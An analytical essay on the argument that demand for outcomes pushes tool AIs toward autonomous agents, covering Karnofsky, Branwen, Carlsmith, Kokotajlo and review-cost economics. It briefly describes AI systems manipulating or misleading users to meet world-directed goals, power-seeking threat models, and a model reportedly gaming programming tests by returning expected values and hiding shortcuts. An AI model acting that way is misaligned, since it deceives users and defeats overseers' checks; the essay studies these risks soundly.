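# The argument that buyers want outcomes from AI, and that this turns tools into agents

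## Tools, agents and the argument in five steps

A tool AI produces information, advice or a work product and leaves it to a person to act on it. An agent AI takes actions itself to bring about a result, without a person approving each step. Since the early 2010s, some researchers have proposed keeping advanced AI safe by building tools instead of agents. Critics commonly reply with the demand argument: because buyers value outcomes, the market pushes tool AIs to become agent AIs. People who pay for advice want the profit, the cure or the won case that the advice is supposed to lead to, and they will pay more for an AI that achieves that result itself.

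### Report or execute

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the standard example of a tool, Google Maps. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that hoped to make superhuman AI "Friendly", for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. He had already tried out this distinction in emails with Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Readers of the web forum LessWrong discussed this criticism separately under the title *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

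Google Maps works out several possible routes, scores each on factors like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can print that route, discard it, or change the settings to get another. Karnofsky wrote that the program has no overall quantity to maximise, so there is no reason for it to trick anybody.

He then described each kind of program as two instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. A tool then summarises that calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also score well. An agent executes A instead.

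Karnofsky deliberately put the whole difference between a tool and an agent in the last instruction. Programmers can choose that instruction wherever they can separate calculating from acting, and he thought nearly all existing software allowed this. Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers aloud, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each. This also makes the demand argument possible, because a vendor who can easily turn an agent into a tool can usually turn a tool into an agent too.

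### Outputs, outcomes and objectives

An output is what the AI hands over, and an outcome is the change in the world that the buyer hopes for. If a traveller asks for the fastest way to the airport, the output is a list of turns and the outcome is being at the check-in desk in time.

An AI's objective can concern its output or the world outside it. An output-directed objective is a goal met by the quality of the output itself, whatever happens afterwards, such as producing the route with the shortest estimated time based on the available map and traffic data. A world-directed objective is a goal met only if the world outside the AI ends up in a certain state, such as the traveller being at the airport by nine. When nothing unexpected happens on the journey, both objectives lead to the same directions.

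The difference between the two objectives shows when a bridge closes ten minutes into the drive. Under the output-directed objective, the job was complete, and done well, once the route appeared on the screen. Under the world-directed objective, the job is now failing, and anything that might still make it succeed has value, such as a new route, a call to the airline or, for a very capable and unrestricted system, a way of getting the bridge reopened that people would object to. The world-directed objective can also reward misleading the traveller. If the traveller likes the slow coast road, an output-directed planner simply lists it with its estimated time, but a planner that succeeds only on arrival would score better by making the road sound worse than it is.

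A system is output-directed only if it aims at one output at a time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question-answering system with the goal of minimising its *future* prediction errors has an implicit incentive to make the future easier to predict, and to manipulate its users into asking easier questions. A route planner with that goal would benefit if everyone in the city drove the same way every day, because traffic would be easier to predict.

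Whether a system acts on its own is a separate question from what its objective covers, though people often confuse the two. A planner that only prints directions can still have a world-directed objective, if its developer trained it on whether drivers arrived and rewarded whatever wording got them to comply. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in today's language models, where training that rewards answers for their effect on human raters favours answers that steer people. Conversely, a program that orders a taxi as soon as it has computed the route, without asking anyone, may have no goal beyond completing the order correctly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). On his definition, a system that can only answer questions may still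 be an agentic planner if it selects its answers to promote its objectives, but writing out a business plan on request does not make a system one.

People in the field use the word "agent" loosely. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) does not adopt a definition, but lists four properties that systems have to varying degrees: they can reach a goal without exact instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, behave as if pursuing an objective, and plan over many steps. The definition of agent AI at the start of this section is based only on the lack of human mediation, so whether such a system pursues an objective still has to be established.

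### Why build tools at all

The safety case for tools depends mostly on the objective. Many different world-directed goals are easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and protection from being switched off, so a capable system might seek these things even if nobody intended it to. Theorists call this instrumental convergence. A planner whose work ends with the list of turns has no use for any of them, and the person who must act on the list can check it first and decline. Later proposals developed this idea. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offered a collection of AI services as an alternative to a single goal-pursuing mind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio et al., 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the means of acting) together, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that has intelligence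 but no goals and only restricted means of acting.

A design like this protects people only where developers use it. If the demand argument is right, a company that sells only tools loses its customers to one that sells agents, so a careful developer can't keep AI a tool by acting alone. That would take a law, a treaty or something else that binds competitors. Karnofsky had addressed an early, related worry, that people would build agents to outrace their rivals for power. He answered that the proper remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point about remedies, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to build agents. His own proposal even made some allowance for that pressure, since he suggested that people could let a tool skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that its requests for more data were reliable.

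### The five steps

Spelled out, the demand argument runs as follows.

1. Buyers value outcomes.
2. An output yields an outcome only if someone acts on it.
3. An AI that also does the acting is worth more, after counting its added risks.
4. Developers build what is worth more.
5. What they build has world-directed objectives of the kind that safety arguments worry about.

Steps 1 and 2 are nearly trivial. Some people do buy an output for its own sake, such as a story, but almost everyone who wants driving directions wants them in order to get somewhere. Pricing by result writes step 1 into a contract. The seller charges only when an agreed result occurs, instead of by user, hour or amount of use. For example, a routing company might bill a delivery firm only for parcels that arrived on time. This pricing doesn't establish step 3, because the company could bill the same way for routes that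 human drivers follow. Step 2 also doesn't specify who acts. Drivers have followed Google's routes for years with almost no extra effort, since they were going to be in the car anyway.

Much of the dispute is about step 3. Suppose the delivery firm employs a dispatcher who checks each morning's routes before the vans leave. The dispatcher is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve what an AI proposes before it takes effect. Removing the dispatcher saves a wage and half an hour, but the firm loses the one person who would have noticed a van heading for a bridge that is too low. Whether the firm benefits depends on how often the AI errs, how much an error costs, how many errors the dispatcher catches and how much the half hour is worth. Knowing what buyers want doesn't settle this. Genewein and colleagues accept that high capability does not strictly require agency, but they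 still expect the pressure to cut human oversight to push systems towards autonomy, which is a prediction about how this trade-off will usually turn out.

What an agent is "worth" also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Buyers and sellers weigh only the risks they expect to bear themselves. If the harm from a mistake falls on strangers, it doesn't reduce what buyers will pay, so an agent can sell well while leaving society worse off. Courts and regulators can make the firm pay for such harm, so step 3 is partly a question about law.

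Step 4 is an ordinary claim about business. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, states that companies are rapidly improving the agentic abilities of their systems because capable agents are profitable. The step is hard to dispute as a description of what usually happens, though the law can forbid a profitable product and a developer can decline to make one.

The remaining dispute is over step 5. A driverless taxi has a small world-directed objective that ends when the passenger gets out. Carlsmith's argument about dangerous AI concerns systems that combine advanced capabilities and agentic planning with what he calls strategic awareness, a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power over people would bring. He counts various self-driving cars as planners but says they lack this awareness. Buyers could therefore have AI act for them in many ways without getting the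 kind of agent that worries him.

Evidence that customers want machines to act is not yet evidence that they want machines with open-ended aims, and some statements of the demand argument leave out this distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts a tool that follows an instruction such as "send this email" with an agent that pursues an outcome such as "increase customer satisfaction", and concludes that selection pressures favour the agent. But a program that sends an email also acts, so the two differ in how open-ended their aims are. Definitions can also hide the distinction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes "persistent objectives" in its definition of agentic AI, so anyone who adopts that definition has already assumed much of step 5.

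Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that competitors would outcompete any non-agentic system, and their answer amounts to denying step 5. In their proposal, the system as a whole may search, run code and gather information, but its agency is confined to explicit program code that people can audit, or to human procedures. The learned component that makes the predictions is never trained on the consequences of its answers. They leave the design of a full agent of this kind to later work, so nobody yet knows how well one would compete.

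Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that division of labour solves the problem by itself. He imagines automating a chief executive with separate systems: one predicts a plan's effect on long-term earnings, another generates plans that should score well, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into tasks. Together they plan strategically to maximise earnings, even though none of them need be trying to do so. The kind of product also matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) attributes the safety of ordinary tools to their local scope, since a simple algorithm has no representation of its own existence in the world. It also observes that many companies are keen to build general assistants that do have representations of themselves and their users.

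### Three arguments that are easy to confuse with this one

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the best-known version of the demand argument but puts more emphasis on another claim, that agents also learn and reason better. The methods that learn how to act can also choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent, because it can always refrain from acting, should with enough experience match any tool and beat it wherever acting helps. If that is right, even a traveller who wanted only the list of turns would get a better list from an agent. The demand argument does not depend on this claim, since an agent no more capable than the tool could outsell it by saving the customer some work. Choosing what to look up also does not require a world-directed objective. Bengio and colleagues would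 permit such choices so long as success means a more accurate answer to the current question.

Training might also produce agency that nobody asked for. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agentic planners: their usefulness, the possibility that the cheapest available way of building capable systems happens to produce them, and the possibility that planning develops in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text. He illustrates the second reason with tables. If flammable wood is the only affordable material, carpenters will make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for fireproof ones. Only the first reason belongs to the demand argument, and Carlsmith gives it the most weight. He writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that agentic planners were not uniquely useful.

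Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* makes an argument that doesn't involve buyers. If someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most effective of them. For almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not say this openly, since the conversion could be a side effect of something complicated. One commenter objected that people who ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells do not get the route to Timbuktu. The reply in the same discussion was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a related point about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer, the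 danger lies in which plan it selects, even if it cannot carry out any plan itself.

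## Who has made the claim, from 2011 to 2026

### The letters of 2011

Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn debated much of the demand argument five years before Branwen's essay put it in its best-known form. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supported the Singularity Institute. Their exchange, published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), began with a call in May and continued by email until late June.

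Tallinn worried at first that a tool could easily be turned into an agent. On 13 May he wrote that a powerful question-answering system is unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it what to do next and then does it. His example was a program that repeatedly asks which data to send over the internet in order to strip the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied two days later that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody manages to connect the two, and he called doing so "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

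On 22 June Karnofsky generalized the point. He wrote that nearly all software to date makes predictions and suggestions for a person to consider, because such software is the safest and most useful to people. He added that people connect it to something that acts only once they are very confident that this is safe. Like the demand argument, his reasoning started from what users want, but he reached the opposite conclusion, that they want advice. He was denying step 3, the claim that an AI is worth more if it also acts.

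Tallinn had raised the main difficulty with this on 25 May. He asked whether several groups, each owning a very capable planner, would not be under enormous pressure to improve its predictions, sabotage the others, and cut the time it spends waiting for a person. The last of these is an early form of steps 3 and 4, though it concerns rival owners rather than customers. Once a planner has listed the turns, it is idle until the driver asks another question, so an owner who removes the driver gets more work out of the same machine.

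Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered. He expected the first reckless owner to use the planner to design superweapons and take control before any long competition could develop. He also thought this owner would keep the system in its advisory role, because a greedy person would be very unwilling to let it act freely in the world. His answer depends on one owner taking control almost at once. Several companies now sell comparable systems and compete for the same customers, so Tallinn's question has become more relevant than Karnofsky expected.

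At the end of the exchange, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that three things would all be true: the first general AI would be a planner in the style of Google Maps, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10% because it joined so many conditions, and probably less than 1% once he counted other evidence. These figures cover far more than the demand argument, so they don't show how strong either man thought the commercial pressure was. Karnofsky's explanation of the disagreement is more useful here. He thought they differed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would be likely to use a particular sort of AI.

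### Software that never asks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 to Karnofsky's published criticism. Most of the reply concerns whether a planner that only reports would be safe, but in one passage he disputed the claim that software naturally gives advice, and he gave several counterexamples. A computer reallocates memory without asking its user. A car adjusts its fuel mix and stability control without consulting the driver. Factory robots move their own arms, and nobody replaces them with bracelets that use blinking lights to tell a worker where to reach. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the small part of software that talks to them and overlook the rest.

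Yudkowsky explained the pattern by arguing that asking a person takes time and attention, which is worthwhile only if the answer improves the result enough. He thought that it usually doesn't. He treated programs that do take human advice, such as theorem provers that follow a mathematician's suggested route, as exceptions found mainly where people can do something that machines can't yet. He also answered Karnofsky's remark about reasonable people fairly directly, saying that AI programmers were generally more interested in building self-driving cars than in "just" building Google Maps.

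Unlike the letters, the passage supports step 3 with real products. But Yudkowsky was defending his institute against the charge that it had neglected an obvious solution, so he only needed to show that tool AI wasn't obvious. He left open whether it was the best design. The examples are also weak evidence that people would stop approving the plans of a system that thinks of new kinds of action. People willingly let a stability controller adjust the brakes without approving each adjustment, but they have already approved the rule it follows. Engineers decide in advance how it should respond, test it, and confine it to one job.

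In the same reply, Yudkowsky also imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. A human reviewer couldn't verify that the protein folds as predicted. If reviewers can't judge a proposal, review adds delay but little protection, so there is more commercial reason to drop it and less safety reason to keep it. Laboratory tests would partly solve the problem here, since they can be run on a protein that nobody fully understands. But they take time, and many business decisions allow no equivalent trial.

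Karnofsky later revised a related belief. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he recalled wondering why so few relevant experts worried about whether AI would share human values. He had guessed that they had strong reasons not to worry, and the distinction between tools and agents had seemed a good candidate for one. He gave up this guess as he got to know researchers in the field. This change concerned the experts' reasons, so it doesn't show whether he still thought that users preferred advice.

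### What people want instead of advice

By the time Branwen wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, also in 2016, the economic argument was familiar enough for the essay to introduce it as the one "most commonly pointed out". Branwen's contribution was to state it in terms of what buyers want. Autonomous agents, the essay says, are what people and the free market want, and anything else is a stand-in. It illustrates this with pairs:

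| What a tool offers | What people want, according to Branwen |
|---|---|
| A good score on a standard image-recognition test | To find a particular personal photo again |
| Excellent advice on which stock to buy for a few microseconds | A machine that keeps producing money |
| A drone's report of where Osama bin Laden was an hour ago | To have killed him on sight |
| Good directions to a destination | To be there without having driven |

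The list makes steps 1 and 2 vivid, but not all of its items support the later steps. A search tool can find a photo, and the user then has no further action to hand over. That item contrasts a laboratory score with a useful product. The car journey does require action, but the job ends on arrival. Killing a man on sight also has an end. A mistaken identification would matter most there, and the buyer would have the best reason to keep a person involved. Only the money machine has no natural stopping point. Anyone who concludes from this list that buyers want open-ended agents is relying mainly on the second row.

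Branwen supports step 3 with cases from trading and chess in which the human had become the slow or error-prone part of the process. The essay also cites American military drones. The Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee them, and Branwen saw signs that operational pressure was reducing human control to rubber-stamping. This extends the argument beyond consumer markets, since armies also want results and have rivals that may automate first. Branwen adds that people's preferences differ, so some will choose agents even if most don't. That is enough to show that agents will exist, but whether they displace tools depends on how much of an advantage the early adopters gain.

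Branwen then makes a concession that later versions of the argument often omit. Unusual situations, legal regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and worry about many systems failing together (somebody hacking a whole fleet of drones, for instance) "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", although "the pressure will always be there". He therefore predicts a lasting incentive but accepts that something could hold adoption back indefinitely. He also predicts that, in practice, people will systematically prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse than tools. The economic part of the essay strongly supports steps 1 to 4 but gives very little support to step 5, because it doesn't cover what kind of objective the preferred agents would have.

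### Carlsmith's 80 per cent

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith completed in April 2021, makes the claim one premise of a longer argument and gives it a probability. Carlsmith estimates a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. If so, he puts the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%, which makes the chance of both about 52%. He describes all his numbers as unstable and subjective.

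The 80% covers more than the demand argument, because it also includes cases where planners are merely the cheapest systems to build or emerge by accident. Carlsmith doesn't give a figure for usefulness alone.

Carlsmith's case for usefulness begins with the kinds of task people care about. Selling a profitable product, running a successful experiment or winning a military campaign all involve choosing actions by their likely results, often in new circumstances with little room for trial and error. People who want help with business, military or political strategy will also want a system that can recognise the levers of real-world power. This gives step 5 some support that earlier statements of the demand argument lack, because these clients are asking for an AI that understands what power can achieve. The support is partial because Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner includes systems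 that plan only when someone gives them a task and keep no goal afterwards. A buyer could therefore get the strategic understanding from an AI without lasting goals.

Carlsmith also expects people to slow systems down more as the systems become faster and more sophisticated, which would create pressure for fuller automation. He quotes Branwen's list in a footnote, including the concession.

He attributes the remaining 20% mainly to the chance that planning combined with strategic awareness isn't as useful as it seems, perhaps because collections of specialised systems can do the work. He distrusts the intuition that a task must require a given ability because people use that ability for it, and says that such predictions have a poor record. For example, he was unsure whether the language models of the time, which could write complex code, or AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft*,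 planned in the relevant sense, although someone might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. Even if the incentives prove strong, he expects many kinds of non-agentic systems to operate alongside the agents.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute), thought this gave tools too much credit. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that an AI able to design a device that works has already directed its reasoning towards consequences in the world. He thinks it matters little whether the AI moves machinery itself or gives people blueprints to build from.

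Soares gives the example of a model that learns how proteins interact by minimising its average error over the position of every atom. Most of those atoms lie in the middle of a large enzyme, while an engineer cares about the few at the site where it binds to something else. Most of the training will therefore go towards atoms that are irrelevant to the engineer. To get a design that does its job, some process has to concentrate on the questions that matter for the result. If Soares is right, buyers who only insist that a tool's output work are already asking for the reasoning that worries him. Step 3 would then hardly matter, since people could face the danger even if the market never turned a tool into an agent.

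Carlsmith replied that it matters how the blueprint came about. A system could aim only to produce a plan that a second system will rate highly, without aiming for anything that happens once people build the device. Soares answered that any system whose plans would work is at least close to dangerous, and that anyone who managed to give it such a narrow goal would already have solved the hard part of making AI safe. They disagreed about whether developers can build a powerful system with an output-directed objective, which can't be settled by knowing what customers want.

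### Every important competition

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew a much stronger conclusion in a series of posts begun in 2021. He claims that once human-level AI agents are possible, they will be able to beat the teams of humans and tools that exist at the time in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. Carlsmith had left a one-in-five chance that incentives for such agents would not be strong. Kokotajlo thinks a future in which tools do the various jobs better and more cheaply is incoherent, "or at least very implausible". He says Branwen's essay inspired his views more than anything else did.

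Kokotajlo argues that improvements in tools will not always keep the people who use them ahead of agents, because agents can use the same tools. The remaining difference is whether a person takes part in the decisions. He compares that person to a passenger in a car, who becomes dead weight when the engine is powerful enough and the journey difficult enough that trying to add the passenger's muscle power is counterproductive.

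The reply about shared tools refutes the idea that better tools alone will protect human teams. But the analogy proves less than Kokotajlo needs, because a passenger supplies no power yet still chooses the destination, and a person might keep that role in a firm where agents do everything else. To justify the word "every", he would have to show that in each contest the delay a person causes outweighs what they add, and that each contest rewards performance alone. If a court admits only licensed lawyers, for example, an agent can't win the case even if it argues better than any of them. Kokotajlo presented the posts as ideas he had never got round to turning into rigorous research. They are best read as a forceful statement of step 3 for the special case of unrestricted competition.

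Two years later, readers of a web forum tried to judge the early predictions. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one reader credited Karnofsky with anticipating the boom in generative AI, systems that produce text or images on request. The reader also thought Branwen's prediction was turning out to be the better one in the end, because people were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could to capture the economic value. Both judgements can be right, since Karnofsky was describing the form general AI would take by default, and Branwen was describing where commercial pressure would push it.

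Another participant doubted step 5 because chatbots follow most requests with a good deal of common sense. A robot built on one would presumably fill a cauldron when asked without flooding the room, a task that a 2017 story about the dangers of AI had presented as extremely hard to specify. Others answered that a system's visible behaviour might conceal something worse, and that chatbots' common sense doesn't help if somebody trains a single-minded planner. These are forum comments about the models of 2023, so they are weak evidence, but they show that a person can accept the first four steps and still doubt the fifth.

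### Restatements for an age of agents

By 2025 companies were openly saying that they wanted to build agents, so writers could report step 4 instead of predicting it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because this makes business sense, users want it and investors are excited. It cites the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who wrote that January that the first agents might "join the workforce" during the year, and Microsoft's developer conference, whose theme was the "age of AI agents". These announcements are good evidence of what companies intended to sell, but weaker evidence of what customers would pay for, since every seller says people want its next product.

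The supplement also argues that training itself makes AI systems more driven, whatever their makers intend. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of writing a general solution. Some users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted this behaviour, so the example supports the claim that dangerous objectives can arise without market demand. Buyers even have a reason to resist such behaviour, because a programmer who wants working code is badly served by code that only passes its tests.

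*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the same year, states the argument in its most deterministic form. It says that tools "naturally evolve toward agency" because complex tasks require autonomous optimisation under uncertainty, and it attributes the change to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". It repeats Branwen's photo and money machine nearly word for word but leaves out the passage about law and fear of disaster. Carlsmith warned against the sort of inference it makes about what tasks require. The chapter is more cautious on step 5. It defines agency by observable behaviour, as consistently steering towards a target despite obstacles, and says that agency isn't inherently risky but becomes dangerous when combined with other abilities such as deception.

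Economists have meanwhile begun to describe the same product with less alarm. Bryan (2025), an economist at the University of Toronto, borrows the example of an AI that is given $100,000 and told to set up a web store and earn $1,000,000. That objective is plainly world-directed and far more open-ended than driving a passenger to the airport. Bryan expects large economic effects because agents need less task-specific training than older machine-learning models and less human intervention than chatbots. He calls the implications potentially immense but does not claim that firms will have to adopt agents.

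### The investors' version

Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, restated the demand argument in March 2026 as advice to founders. In *Services*, he divides AI products into "copilots", which sell a tool to a professional, and "autopilots", which sell the finished work to the professional's client. Harvey, for instance, sells legal software to law firms, while Crosby sells directly to the company that needs a confidentiality agreement. Bek imagines a business that pays $10,000 a year for the accounting program QuickBooks and $120,000 for an accountant to close its books. Across the economy, he writes, customers spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, so a seller who does the work can compete for the larger sum.

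This adds a motive for the seller that is missing from the earlier statements. A company that sells a tool has to worry that the next general-purpose model will include the same function. If the company sells the work instead, each better model lets it provide the service faster and more cheaply. Bek also suggests that the change will begin with tasks that firms already outsource. The client already has a budget for that work and is used to buying a result, so it can replace one contractor with another, whereas it would have to reorganise to replace its own employees. He sees one obstacle for existing AI companies, because a firm that sells tools to lawyers would have to compete with its own customers to sell legal work.

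Bek writes that the customer is "buying the outcome directly", but much of what he describes is output in the sense used here. A drafted agreement is a document, which the client still has to decide whether to sign, and closed books are a set of accounts. The clearest exception is IT support, where he imagines a provider selling the assurance that "your IT runs", which is a continuing state. His argument also doesn't require AI that works without supervision, because a service company can have its own staff check everything before delivery. Bek expects people to keep the tasks that need judgement for now, although he thinks AI will gradually learn those too. He says the work in management consulting, a market he puts at $300–400 billion, is mostly judgement, and he names no promising company there. The essay supports steps 1 and 4 well, but it supports step 3 only where the service company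 can also do without human checking. Bek says almost nothing about step 5.

Bek has an interest in being believed. The podcast profile *Julien Bek* (20VC, 2026) lists Rillet and Tacto among the companies he has worked with at Sequoia, and his essay presents both as examples of firms building in these markets. The essay ends by inviting founders of autopilot companies to contact him. An investor at another fund endorsed the thesis in Notion Capital's *Betting on Service-as-Software* and mentioned that the fund had backed several companies of this type. Such investments show that investors take the forecast seriously, and the money helps bring about step 4, but they don't show that there will be customers.

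How much a seller of finished work could earn is also uncertain. Beliūnas (2026), who writes a financial technology newsletter, answered Bek's essay within weeks with the figure that companies spend three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. If that is even roughly right, the seller can't expect to collect the accountant's $120,000, because competition would pass most of the saving to the client. The client would then have an even better reason to switch, but the seller would have less reason to make the offer.

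### Tendency or inevitability

The research group AI Impacts makes the mildest version of the claim, writing in *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* that AI systems that pursue preferences are likely to be "often" more commercially desirable than tools. The page was still a stub when last edited in July 2024 and doesn't estimate the size of these incentives. Its claim could hold even if most AI products remained tools, and the lasting pressure Branwen describes could exist even if the law kept agents out of whole professions. Kokotajlo's "every important competition" and the "inexorable" incentives of *The AI Risk Spectrum* leave much less room for such exceptions.

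These writers are not independent sources. Carlsmith quotes Branwen, Kokotajlo names Branwen as his main inspiration, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites both Branwen and Kokotajlo for its examples. The claim became stronger along part of this chain, with little new evidence about buyers. Bek starts instead from what companies spend on services, so his essay is more informative about demand than its commercial purpose might suggest.

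The versions also differ in what could refute them. Branwen describes a pressure toward agents that is always present but may never prevail, which is consistent with any level of adoption. The testable part of his argument is the prediction that people will choose agents unless the agents are considerably worse. The claims that agents are inevitable are easier to test, because a large, lasting market in which people could use capable agents but still paid for advice would be strong evidence against them.

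## When an AI that acts is worth more than one that advises

Economists call it derived demand when people want one thing for the sake of another. Alfred Marshall explained in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that people want bread for itself, but want flour mills and ovens only because these help to make bread. A company that pays for legal advice because it wants to win a case has a derived demand for the advice, so the first two steps of the demand argument are an ordinary application of Marshall's idea.

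Marshall also worked out that the most a buyer will pay for one input is the price of the finished product minus the cost of everything else that goes into it. Suppose a result is worth $100 to a firm, and the firm has to spend $30 on staff who check an AI tool's advice and carry it out. The firm will then pay up to $70 for the tool. It would pay up to $100 for an agent that did the whole job equally well. The $30 difference is the cost of the staff. If the result were worth $1,000, the firm would pay more for either product, but the difference would still be $30. Step 3 therefore depends on what the human part of the work costs and contributes, and not directly on how much buyers want the outcome.

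### Drills and holes

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Harvard Business School professor Theodore Levitt liked to tell his students that people don't want a quarter-inch drill, they want a quarter-inch hole. Levitt credited the line to Leo McGivena, an advertising man. Barry Popik's *Don’t sell drills—sell holes* finds a version as early as December 1942, in a newspaper advertisement for life insurance. The advertisement reported that over a million men had bought quarter-inch drills in one year, though none of them wanted the drills.

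Buyers who want a hole may still prefer to buy a drill. The million men in the advertisement did, although they could have paid a carpenter instead. A drill was the better purchase for someone who was already at home, knew where the hole should go and expected to need more holes later. The management scholar Clayton Christensen, whom the Wharton article also discusses, complained that companies quote Levitt but still judge themselves by the drill's features rather than by the customer's experience of trying to get the right hole. A company could respond to that complaint and still sell drills, by making one that is easier to aim.

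Terence Eden's blog post *AI isn't a drill, and your users don't want holes* extends the remark by asking why anyone wants the hole. They want it for a picture hook, so that they can hang a picture, have a pleasant home and eventually find a mate. This series of goals has no obvious end, so knowing that buyers want outcomes isn't enough to tell how much of the work they want to hand over. Someone may happily let a machine drill the hole and still prefer to choose the picture. Eden also describes small businesses that have little use for AI, whether it acts or advises. A plumber with more work than he can handle is already good at picking the lucrative jobs, and the local charity shop needs volunteers to sort donations more than it needs a chatbot.

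### A break-even rule

Suppose that a tool and an agent have the same price and achieve the buyer's goal equally often. The buyer should then prefer the agent when:

cost of human review and execution > added chance of a serious error × cost of that error

The left side covers the time a reviewer spends checking the AI's proposal and carrying it out. The right side counts only the errors the reviewer would have stopped. If an AI gets 4% of cases seriously wrong and the reviewer catches three quarters of those, removing the reviewer raises the rate of serious errors from 1% to 4%.

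Two invented cases show how the rule works:

| Invented case | Human review and execution | Added risk × cost of the mistake | Better choice | Added risk at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund in a shop | $4 | 1% × $50 = $0.50 | Agent | 8% |
| Court filing | $2,000 | 3% × $100,000 = $3,000 | Tool | 2% |

Each refund takes $4 of staff time, while letting the AI issue it adds a 1% risk of a $50 mistake, an average loss of 50 cents. The shop therefore gains $3.50 per refund by using the agent. For the court filing, a lawyer's time costs $2,000, but leaving the lawyer out adds a 3% risk of losing $100,000, an average loss of $3,000. The client is $1,000 better off keeping the lawyer and using the AI as a tool. The agent becomes the better choice only if the added risk falls below 2%.

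The pressure to use an agent therefore rises with the AI's reliability and falls with the stakes. If better models cut the added risk on court filings to 1%, the client would be $1,000 better off using the agent there too. Agents should spread first through work where mistakes cost little, and later to work where mistakes cost more, if they become reliable enough. Expensive reviewers speed this up. If the lawyer charged $5,000 for the same work, the client would already do better with the agent at an added risk of 3%.

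The rule compares averages, so a client who would go bankrupt after losing $100,000 has reason to keep the lawyer even when the added risk is somewhat below 2%. The rule also counts only the errors that the buyer pays for, and the law partly determines which errors those are.

Marshall argued that when builders can't do without plasterers and the other inputs become cheaper, more of the price of a house is left to pay the plasterers. A reviewer whose approval the buyer can't do without is in the same position, and could charge more as AI does the rest of the work more cheaply. Marshall thought the principle of substitution limits this power, because builders who find plasterers too expensive use less plaster or hire people from outside the trade. The substitute for a reviewer is an AI that needs no review, so high review fees increase the reward for building one.

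A buyer can also have people review some actions and not others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost per action when an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the formula reduces to the break-even rule of reviewing everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If errors do spread, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1. In the paper, this share is 0.78 when harm is about a third of the review cost, so people review roughly a fifth of the actions. The share falls to 0.08 when harm is 80% of the review cost, and to zero once harm exceeds the review cost.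 In the invented refund case, where h is $0.50 and c is $4, the shop should stop reviewing unless β is above 3.5.

*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a working system that checks business accounts for signs that an intruder has taken them over. An AI agent examines an account in 175 seconds on average, and a much faster program then decides what to do. Nobody approves the program's routine decisions, but human reviewers remain for a subset of managed accounts, where a false alarm would do the most damage to a real business.

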